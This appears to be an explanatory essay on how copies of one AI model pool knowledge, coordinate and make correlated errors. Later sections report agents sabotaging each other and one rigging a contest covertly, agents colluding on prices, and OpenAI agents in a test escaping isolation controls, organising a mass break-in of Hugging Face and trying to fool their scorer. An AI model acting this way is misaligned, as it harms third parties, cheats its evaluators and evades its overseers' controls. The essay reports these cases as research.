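The copies that people use at work today generally don't average anything with each other. Their weights stay fixed while they work, so they can share what they find out only as text. Even a chatbot that seems to have learned something from a user is usually working with stored text from the conversation, as the OhmyNews article stresses. According to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it, and their context, which is the text they have to work with.

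As with Shulman's saved emulations, an operator can copy an agent's entire context and start a hundred new agents from it, so knowledge can pass from one copy to many without loss.

Combining what many copies have learned is harder, because some copy has to read it all. If a thousand copies each write a 500-word report every day and read everyone else's, each has to read about half a million words a day. Doubling the number of copies quadruples the total reading. With averaging, each copy sends one set of changes and receives one average, however many copies there are. According to Anthropic, passing context to another agent takes about as many resources as acting on it, so a group that keeps every copy fully informed could easily use more resources on that than on the work itself. The copies can share summaries instead, but whichever copy writes a summary has to guess what the others will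 need.

Some methods convey more than text without merging any weights. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network's outputs. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, the teacher supplies its probabilities for all of the roughly 32,000 tokens that could come next. Hinton points out that even the tiny probabilities carry information. A network that recognises a BMW in a picture gives "garbage truck" a very low probability, but a much higher one than "carrot", and the student learns from this which things resemble each other. The two networks can have different designs. The student still has to train, so distillation speeds up teaching but isn't instant.

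Copies could also send each other their internal states. As a model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it uses to choose the next token. A choice among 32,000 tokens conveys at most 15 bits, while a list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds about 65,000 bits. Copies with the same weights compute these lists in the same way, so one copy could in principle continue from another's thoughts without translating them into words. *Mindmeld* argues that AIs could merge into one mind through such exchanges, but acknowledges that the real limits are how much an AI can process, perhaps millions of bits a second, and how well one model can use another's internal states. At a million bits a second, an AI would take about eleven and a half days to process a trillion bits.

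### A central mind that absorbs its copies

Patel goes further than Hinton and expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" in fully automated firms. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a central AI, "mega-Sundar", that constantly sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they have learned through written summaries, shared internal states and direct edits to its weights. It can therefore know about every customer conversation and every engineering decision, whereas a human chief executive knows the company mainly through filtered reports and meetings.

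But the specialists in Patel's imagined company are distilled versions of the central mind, mega-Sundar, and he suggests they may be smaller than it. Hinton's method needs exactly the same model on both sides, so mega-Sundar could not average its weights with theirs. Direct edits would require knowing which weights hold which insight, and summaries have the drawbacks of any other text. Distilling the specialists' knowledge back into mega-Sundar could work, but it would take more training. Patel also thinks restricting the copies to short messages might help, because the sender would have to work out what matters, whereas a copy that sends its entire internal state leaves that work to the receiver.

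Merging could also be worth the trouble because it could reveal connections that neither mind would know to look for. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) gives the example of a phenomenon in economics that resembles one in physics, where only somebody with deep knowledge of both fields would notice. An economist and a physicist wouldn't know that it was worth spending months teaching each other, and the economist wouldn't know what to search for in a database. If their minds merged, or "coalesced", each could use the other's knowledge without first having to learn it, and they could notice the connection quickly.

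Sotala and Valpola describe merging human minds as the reverse of an operation that cuts the connections between the two halves of a brain and leaves two separate minds. Merging can range from an occasional exchange of information to a single stream of thought. Because each area of the brain has to learn from experience what the signals from other areas mean, they expect a brain to need days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension that could link it to other minds. Copies of one AI model start out much more alike than two brains do, but a model that has only worked with its own internal states may still need training before it can make good use of another copy's.

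Even a complete merger doesn't guarantee that the merged network will reach the economist's insight. Patel imagines that the firm will give "due consideration" to everything that millions of copies have learned. Merging does give the network an opportunity that separate experts lack to connect those lessons. But a million lessons can form about 500 billion pairs, and nothing in the averaging rule makes the network search for the few that matter.

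Merging could also undo the stability that Shulman wanted from his resets. Sotala and Valpola think it might be possible to transfer memories and skills without the associated desires. Averaging weights doesn't separate them, because the changes in a copy's weights include any changes to its aims. The other copies will usually outweigh one in ten thousand that has become dishonest, but if all of them learned to shade the truth during a year of negotiations, the average preserves that habit in full. Sotala and Valpola add that an enemy could build a flawed mind for a rival group to absorb. To be safe, a hive mind would have to check what it takes in, which would use up some of the time that merging saves.

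### Four agents and the facts they keep to themselves

Anthropic has tested how well copies pool their knowledge when they can only talk. In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice, while facts that only individual members know favour the right one. For example, four agents might have to hire either Ana or Ben. All four know the same three points in Ben's favour, and each also knows a different point in Ana's favour. Each agent knows three points for Ben and one for Ana, but together they know four for Ana and three for Ben.

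Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind about hiring, investments and buying property. The agents discussed the two options and then voted, and each model went through 400 episodes. Most of the group voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and in between 17% and 36% with each of the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option nearly every time.

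Some of the models scored below 31%, which is how often four agents who each voted at random would have produced at least three votes for the better option. Those models would have done better by ignoring their evidence and guessing. A group that tossed one coin and voted together would have been right half the time.

These results show that some failures to share knowledge have little to do with bandwidth. Each missing fact would have fitted into a sentence or two, and the agents in a group ran on the same model, so they hardly needed to explain their terms. Anthropic notes that the pattern matches research on human groups, in which members either never mention what only they know or don't press the point once a consensus has formed. An agent has to realise that its fact is important and new to the others, and it can't learn from its weights what the others have read. The others then have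 to put one member's fact ahead of the apparent consensus. The test included no human groups, so it doesn't show whether copies do this better or worse than people.

Simply making the agents more trusting would create another problem, because a group that believes every lone dissenter will do well on hidden profiles but badly against liars. In a separate test, Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and scored the agent on decisions such as which route to take. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have worked out who was lying. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62%.

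The single agent's near-perfect score suggests how much copies might gain by merging, since it had in one memory everything that the four had between them. Communicating copies could get much of the same benefit if a rule made each one write down every relevant fact before the discussion started. But both comparisons involve only a handful of facts, which one agent can read at once. Ten thousand copies that had worked for a year would have learned far too much for any one of them to read, so a merged mind would have to keep most of it in its weights or in files and recall facts when it needed them. It could have every fact about the candidates stored and still fail the hiring test because it didn't recall the fourth point in Ana's favour.

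## When does thinking alike help, and when does it hurt?

The agents in Anthropic's hiring test could talk to each other. Copies that can't communicate have to guess what the others will do, and each can guess by asking what it would do itself. As in the games about date formats and login pages, this helps when the copies need to make the same choice and hurts when they need to make different ones, because a copy that changes its choice to avoid the others has to expect them to change theirs in the same way.

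### How often two copies agree

Suppose a model gives answer 1 to some question with probability p₁, answer 2 with probability p₂, and so on up to answer n. Two copies get the question and answer independently. Both give answer i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ, so the chance that they agree on some answer is

A = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ² = Σpᵢ².

The agreement rate, A, is the probability that two copies make the same choice. In a coordination game the copies win when they agree, so they succeed with probability A. In a divergence game they win when they choose differently, so they succeed with probability 1 − A. If each copy independently chooses among three file formats with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, then A = 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66.

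| Each copy's probabilities | Success in a coordination game | Success in a divergence game |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 96% | 4% |

A strong favourite helps in the game where copies must match exactly as much as it hurts in the game where they must differ. Larger groups need a much stronger favourite to match reliably. Ten copies that each choose among three options with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would all agree only about 11% of the time. For all ten to agree 90% of the time, each would have to choose the favourite about 99% of the time.

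Two different models that choose format i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ agree with probability Σpᵢqᵢ. If the second model favors the second format as strongly as the first model favors the first, they agree only 17% of the time, even though each would coordinate well with its own copy.

A player can also choose completely at random. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that, with n possible answers, this wins a coordination game with probability 1/n and a divergence game with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the other player does. When n is 100, the probabilities are 1% and 99%. Diverging should therefore be much easier than coordinating for any player that can choose at random.

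### Naming a city without talking

Ballestero and colleagues tested this on 301 people and 16 AI models. They set 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number, in three versions. In the first, any valid answer would do. In the second, players had to match another randomly chosen player's answer, and in the third they had to give a different one. Each person saw one version and could win a one-dollar bonus. The models did every task 50 times in each version, with no memory of their other answers, so each run of a model was a separate copy in the strict sense.

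| Average agreement rate | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer will do | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Matching pays | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differing pays | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Copies made the same choice more than twice as often as people did when the task rewarded matching, which helped them, but also nearly eight times as often when it rewarded differing, which hurt them.

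Much of the matching was habit, since copies agreed 58% of the time even when they had no reason to. But most models also adjusted to the game. They answered "1" in 5.8% of cases when asked for any positive number, and in 78.8% when they needed to match. Models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 61% agreement to 85% when matching was rewarded, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 89% to 79%, so its default answers would have scored better. Gemma 3 27B agreed with itself in 92% or 93% of cases in all three versions of the game, including the one where it was supposed to differ.

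In their written reasoning, the models usually tried to differ by looking for an obscure answer, but two copies looking for an obscure city can easily find the same one. Even when Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list up to a hundred valid answers and then choose one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time. Truly random choice from the same hundred answers would have given 1%, though a few questions, such as naming a month, have far fewer answers.

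The team then tried several ways of changing these results:

- They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. The lowest temperature raised agreement in all three versions, so it helped with matching and hurt with differing. The highest lowered agreement, but not by a statistically significant amount, and people were still better at differing.
- They told the models that the other player was an identical copy. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when matching paid and fell by 2.0 when differing paid, and neither change was statistically significant. Models that don't reason in writing before they answer were an exception, and became clearly better at differing.
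- They gave each copy a persona, with the age, sex, job, education and ethnicity of one of the human participants. This made the copies behave somewhat more like people, but they were still significantly worse at differing.

Of these changes, pairing different models reduced collisions the most, but it also made matching harder, as the formula implies. Ballestero and colleagues collected their data in November 2025 from models that are no longer the most capable. Reasoning models collided less often than the others, and the best of them did so only 11% or 12% of the time, so the gap may be smaller now.

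A 72% success rate is impressive for players who can't communicate, but the copies still failed more than a quarter of the time at a task that a one-word message would have settled. Thinking alike is therefore most valuable when messages are impossible or dangerous, for example when two copies lose contact during an emergency.

### When the copies don't see the same thing

A shared habit leads to the same answer only if the copies apply it to the same input. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each player chose an option from a list and tried to match the others by finding a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. In the main comparison with people, seven models from three families matched each other more than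 people did when simply asked to pick an option. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

Models from the same family coordinated better than a mixed group because their answers varied less, which agrees with the result for copies. More reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first item on the list. The researchers had shuffled the list, so two copies that did this would choose different items if they saw different orders. People relied more on cultural cues, which don't depend on the order of a list. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to the human level or above.

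The copies may also have different roles, as they do in *Cat & Dog*, a game from Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob, on the other side, must guess which it is. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side without losing points, but they have never agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair a final score of 5. Either player can instead end the game for a reward of a point or less.

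If A is the chance that Alice and Bob read the light the same way, using the light earns them 10A − 10(1 − A) = 20A − 10 points on average. This is more than the guaranteed 5 points only if A is above 0.75. When both are copies that take "on" to mean "cat" with probability q, A is q² + (1 − q)², so they should use the light only if q is above about 85% or below about 15%.

Gemini 3 Pro met that standard. It consistently interpreted "on" as "cat", so it coordinated well with its own copies. It did badly with GPT-5.2, which interpreted the light as a warning of a dog when playing Bob. Most other models had no consistent interpretation. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 53% of games and lost 0.75 points on average.

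Hayler and colleagues then told each model that it was playing with an identical copy of itself, and the results got worse. GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In nearly all the others, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not infer the animal from the light. It acted as though its copies all shared the same natural way of using the light, but they did not.

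In the city-naming experiment, by contrast, the same information made little difference. This is probably because two copies asked to name a city have the same task, so whatever comes to mind first for one will often come to mind first for the other. Alice has to turn an animal into a signal, while Bob has to turn the signal back into an animal, and a model can have strong habits in each role that don't fit together. Copies that do different jobs in a company are more like Alice and Bob than like two people naming cities.

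A little shared history helped much more than knowing the partner was a copy. In a ten-round version of the game with different labels, players could build a convention from earlier rounds, and copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of a possible 100 points. They would have earned 50 by removing the wall every time. Hayler and colleagues also added an instruction to avoid any choice that depended on an arbitrary convention. This made both Grok and GPT-5.2 choose the safe 5 points every time in the single game, but they scored only 50 in the ten-round version because they never built a convention.

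The researchers also tested a divergence game, in which two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Copies of Grok failed 14% of the time. With the added instruction, they failed 30% of the time because each waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues cite a real case of this, a video of two self-driving Waymo cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated because each tried to let the other through.

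Newer models aren't reliably better at this. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### Thirty agents and one name

Agents also make the same choices when they have practical work to do and can talk to each other. In one experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a computer game together. Each had to name a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code). They could have chosen almost any name, but 18 of the 30 chose "mvp-game-loop", so two agents picked at random had at least a 35% chance of sharing a name. In a writing workshop where the agents could choose any subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

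Researchers disagree about how far this sameness extends. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and reported that nearly all the answers fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They concluded that models repeat themselves and resemble each other. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, and only 14% to a weaver.

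Schaeffer and colleagues also criticised how the original study measured similarity. The study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes any two metaphors about time look alike. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas about the same subject were similar enough to count as convergence. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but nobody collected human answers for comparison. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer's team tried, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

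Even on this more cautious account, two answers would often match. Among the answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85% chose the river, so two picked at random would match at least 72% of the time. That does no harm if two people want a line for a birthday card, but it is wasteful if a company has asked a thousand copies for a thousand different ideas.

Thinking alike can do serious harm when the copies compete for something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. An agent that asks more often may gain a little if the others don't, but when they all do it, the requests clog the system. People do this too, as in a bank run. Anthropic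 expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would, though it expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

### Putting every copy on the same bet

Copies that all make the same choice also lose a protection against bad luck that a more varied group gets automatically. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of how a lineage of AI instances grows. The instances share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit them all at once. Each instance either uses some of its resources to help people or uses them all to multiply.

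In one of their examples, a failure occurs in 5% of generations. An instance that helps leaves 1.8 successors in a normal generation and 1 after a failure, because people restore it. An instance that doesn't help leaves 2 and none. Because growth compounds, the long-run growth factor per generation is the product of the two outcomes, each raised to the power of its frequency. If half the instances help, the average is 1.9 successors in a normal generation and 0.5 after a failure, so the factor is 1.9^0.95 × 0.5^0.05, or about 1.78.

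| Share of instances that help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth after a failure | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | ×1.8 | ×1 | ×1.75 |
| Half | ×1.9 | ×0.5 | ×1.78 |
| None | ×2 | ×0 | dies out |

The mixed lineage does best, and after a hundred generations it would be about five times the size of the one in which every instance helps. This depends on the instances choosing separately, so that about half of them help. If one coin toss decided for all of them in each generation, the first failure that came when nobody was helping would destroy the whole lineage. Lo and Zhao prove that if all the instances act alike, the long-run logarithmic growth rate is a weighted average of the rates for the two pure strategies. Such a lineage therefore does best by always using the better strategy instead of alternating.

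In this example, acting alike reduces growth by less than 2% per generation, as long as the group chooses the right action. If the group misjudges how often failures occur and chooses the wrong action, it loses everything. A group of people who disagreed about the risk would probably have had some members taking each action.

### What numbers and roles can fix

An operator can number the copies, which helps with more than assigning tasks. Copy 7 can put a 7 in its branch name so that no other copy uses the same name. A general rule that the lower number goes first would also settle many clashes that nobody foresaw, such as the one between the two cars. To hedge a bet, the odd-numbered copies can choose one option and the even-numbered copies the other.

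The copies can also use ordinary software to draw random numbers, which they can't do reliably by thinking of them. If 30 agents each added a random six-digit number to their branch names, the chance that any two got the same number would be about 0.04%.

These remedies take so little effort that collisions are weak evidence against a well-run group of copies. The 18 identical branch names were an inconvenience that one line of instructions could have prevented. But somebody has to give the instructions, and agents don't always organise themselves when they can. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to work together and each create something impressive. Although they could talk to each other, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by tracing rays of light) or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects also ran into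 similar failures.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on rules for shared resources. This could have relieved the overloaded job queue, since agents that take turns don't need to ask 30 times a second. Anthropic adds that the forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

Giving copies different numbers and roles changes what each one does, but not what it believes. If all the copies wrongly think a bridge design is safe, having copy 7 draw the cables and copy 8 check the foundations won't correct the error.

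### How many opinions a thousand copies have

Correlated errors are mistakes that members of a group tend to make together, and statisticians have a simple way to measure what they cost. Suppose n copies each estimate the price of a tunnel and a manager takes the average. Let σ² be the variance of each copy's error, which measures how large the errors typically are. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the average then has variance

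[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is the effective number of independent opinions in the group.

| Correlation ρ | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

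If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent opinions, and so are a million. For a correlation of ρ, the copies can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent opinions. Each copy's error has a part that all the copies share, perhaps because they learned the same outdated price of steel, and a part of its own, such as a slip in the arithmetic. Averaging the copies' answers cancels the slips but not the shared error. If the shared part accounts for half the variance, the correlation is 0.5.

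People's errors are correlated too, because people go to similar schools and read the same news. If the correlation between people were 0.1, a thousand of them would be worth about ten independent opinions, so the copies' disadvantage would be two against ten, not two against a thousand. The copies could also make up for this by being better estimators. If a typical copy is wrong by 10 million dollars and a typical person by 30 million, the copies' combined estimate would still be more accurate, with an error of about 7 million compared with about 9.5 million for the people.

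### Evidence of shared mistakes

ρ has no single value for AI models because it depends on the question, but different models clearly make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

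Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even from different companies. Accurate models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are mistakes other accurate models also make. These percentages aren't the kind of correlation used in the formula. They also come from pairs of different models, and two copies of one model would probably agree even more often, since they differ only in their input and in chance.

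Voting does little to correct such mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The vote also lost to the best model partly because weaker models took part. Fifteen copies of the best model would avoid that problem, but they would share even more of their errors, so voting would correct fewer of them.

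Shared judgement can also affect people outside the group. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt poor matches for the job, but when one firm's model underrates a good applicant, the next firm's model often will too.

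### A critic with the same weights

A manager might assign some copies to act as critics. This helps with slips, because a copy that reads the work afresh may notice a missing zero. It helps much less with mistakes that come from the weights, because the critics have the same weights.

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the flaws in a design. Three independent reviewers would together miss only 0.1% of them. Now suppose the reviewers are copies, and half of the flaws each one misses are missed by every copy because the model learned something wrongly or never learned it. Three copies would then miss 5% of the flaws, fifty times as many as the independent reviewers, and a thousand copies would still miss 5%.

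Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model to grade the answers of others. The judge marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated less accurate models. It overrated models from its own company or family the most. It also marked down correct answers to questions it got wrong, so it underrated better models. Asking the judge to be harsher wouldn't fix either error, because it would still compare the work with its own wrong answer.

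Giving copies different evidence helps more than giving them different roles. If one copy has measured the ground under the bridge and another has read the accident reports, each can correct a mistake the other would have made by relying on general knowledge. But they have to share what they know, and the agents in the hiring test often didn't. Copies may also misread new evidence in the same way, since they interpret it with the same weights.

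The surest checks don't depend on anyone's opinion. A program passes or fails its tests, and a load test shows whether a bridge model holds. Shared mistakes therefore matter less in work where results come back quickly. They matter more in judgments such as which technology to pursue or how a rival government will react to a threat, because the group may not discover its mistake until it has acted.

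A group can also include models with different weights. This gives it more independent opinions, though fewer than one per model, because different models share many mistakes. But a mixed group loses some of the advantages of copies. In the city-naming experiment, different models matched each other only 53% of the time, compared with 72% for copies, and models with different designs can't pool what they learn by averaging their weights.

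## Do copies of one model treat each other as one agent?

Two copies with identical weights can have conflicting aims, because some aims refer to whoever holds them. "The task should be done" means the same in every copy, but "my task should be done" means something different in each. Similarly, two people who both think "I should get this job" have the same thought, but only one of them can get the job.

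Common aims remove the prisoner's dilemma only if both players care about their total payoff. If each copy cares only about its own payoff, the copies are still in conflict. For example, if two companies are suing each other and both hire the same model as their lawyer, the copies will have the same character and skills, but each will try to beat the other.

This is a problem for Shulman's idea of testing one mind very thoroughly and then copying it. A worker who sincerely wants to finish whatever assignment she gets will look loyal in every test she takes alone, but a thousand copies of her can still fight if their assignments conflict.

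### Three copies and one program

Anthropic set up a conflict of this kind among its own models. It told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The program could end up in only one language, so at least two of the three agents had to fail. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent forcibly shut the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In some runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

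The agents made truces when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Many then apologised in writing, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in. One agent running Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly". Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached a settlement within two hours.

The 98% includes some runs in which one Mythos 5 agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done, so it overstates how peaceful the agents were. Anthropic points out that a more capable model can also take forceful action more quickly, so greater ability doesn't by itself make agents cooperate.

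In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which programming language performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to let the others notice. Rust won, and the losers gave up the program gracefully, although this meant abandoning what their users had asked for. The agents behaved more like rival departments in a company than like one mind with one aim, which would have no reason to rig a contest against itself.

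Three human programmers with contradictory orders might well clash too, and Anthropic ran no human teams for comparison. But the experiment shows that copies don't side with each other just because they are copies. These three clashed because of their instructions. An agent that wanted to meet the needs of the program's owners, not just carry out its own order, would have had good reason to stop as soon as it noticed a second agent at work and ask the owners which language they preferred.

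### Moving together in two games

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly reduced their scores. With the earlier payoffs for helping and shirking, each would get 1 in such a round instead of 3.

Identical players seem to have a way out of this. Let q be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice. A copy that helps can then expect 3q, since it gets 3 if the other helps too and nothing otherwise. A copy that shirks can expect q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Helping is better when

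3q > 5 − 4q,

which means when q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

This argument treats a copy's own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Under causal decision theory, that evidence is irrelevant because a player should consider only what its choice causes. Neither copy can change what the other does, so the theory implies that each should shirk even if they are certain to match. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that the main decision theories disagree about when an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself. Thinking alike prevents one copy from exploiting the other, but both could still cooperate and get 3 each or shirk and get 1 each. Anthropic's agents ended up with 1 each. Anthropic gives no figures for this game, so it is hard to tell how general the result is.

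In a pricing game, by contrast, agents that were supposed to compete cooperated. Anthropic used a Bertrand game, in which sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest, so competition should push the price down towards cost. The three to eight agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". They colluded even without a direct channel, by watching the public listings and matching each other's prices to the penny.

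Selfish sellers can have good reason to keep prices high. Suppose four of them buy at 10 and sell at 15, and each serves a quarter of the market. Each makes an average of 1.25 per customer in the whole market. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny wins every customer and makes nearly 5 on each, almost four times as much, until the others respond. If they respond in the next round by cutting their price to 10 for good, nobody profits after that, so undercutting earns more only when fewer than four rounds remain, counting the current one. Human sellers collude for the same reason.

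In both games the copies acted in step, which lowered their own scores in the first and would have cost their customers money in the second. So copies with selfish aims can behave much like one agent as long as they all benefit, as the sellers did. The three agents rewriting the program could not all benefit.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI cooperated on a much larger scale. The company had started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. Some got around the controls meant to keep each agent working alone, began exchanging messages, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

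*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

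About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. A search for all agents that had used the board found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol, a slightly more even split of about 90% to 10%. The group was therefore mostly copies of one model, but the cooperation didn't depend on identical weights.

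Each agent had its own task, but "my task should be done" didn't divide them as it divided the three programmers, because their tasks weren't in competition. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. An agent with such a task could pass only by fooling the automated scorer, and a trick that worked for one would probably work for all. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Whatever one agent found could help the rest, and it could share that just by sending a message.

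A few agents took charge of dividing the work. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it notes, and the new agent then organised hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Recipients often passed parts of the work to others, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with the new agent. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the job.

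The agents also made rules for shared resources. A resource could have an owner, and agents could ask the others to hold off or could veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate with a backup hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file, so it announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules didn't always work as well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and treated their silence as consent. Another found its work overwritten even though it had asked the others to hold off. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who they were.

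Being alike probably helped the agents communicate. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too terse to make sense alone, perhaps because the sender was the same or a similar model working on a similar task. But being alike may also explain a mistake that wasted days of their work. Within hours, the agents had found an illegitimate way to produce the right answers. But they concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they had got those answers, and they spent much of their later work trying to get past this check. OpenAI had never set one up, so the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting the answers they had.

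### Giving up a run for the group

Wijk and colleagues saw no agent free-ride by reading everyone else's findings and spending all its effort on its own task, although this was possible. Most agents shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return, and explicit trades were rare. Agents did prefer work that was also useful to themselves.

Some agents risked their own runs to help the group learn how the scorer worked, which required experiments that could make an agent fail its task or crash permanently. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others, and the agent then seems to have gone ahead.

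The recruiter's argument had some basis, because many of the volunteers had already seen an answer that came from cheating and wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Suppose an agent puts its own chance of passing at 2% and expects an experiment to raise the chances of 500 others by one percentage point each. Volunteering gives up 0.02 expected passes and gains five for the group, so an agent that wants all the tasks done will agree. An agent that wants only its own task done will refuse, because a 2% chance is better than none. The volunteers therefore seem to have given the group some weight, but with so little to lose, they needed only a little concern for it. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments later prepared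 a more ambitious version of its own, but cancelled it minutes before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too high for what the group would learn.

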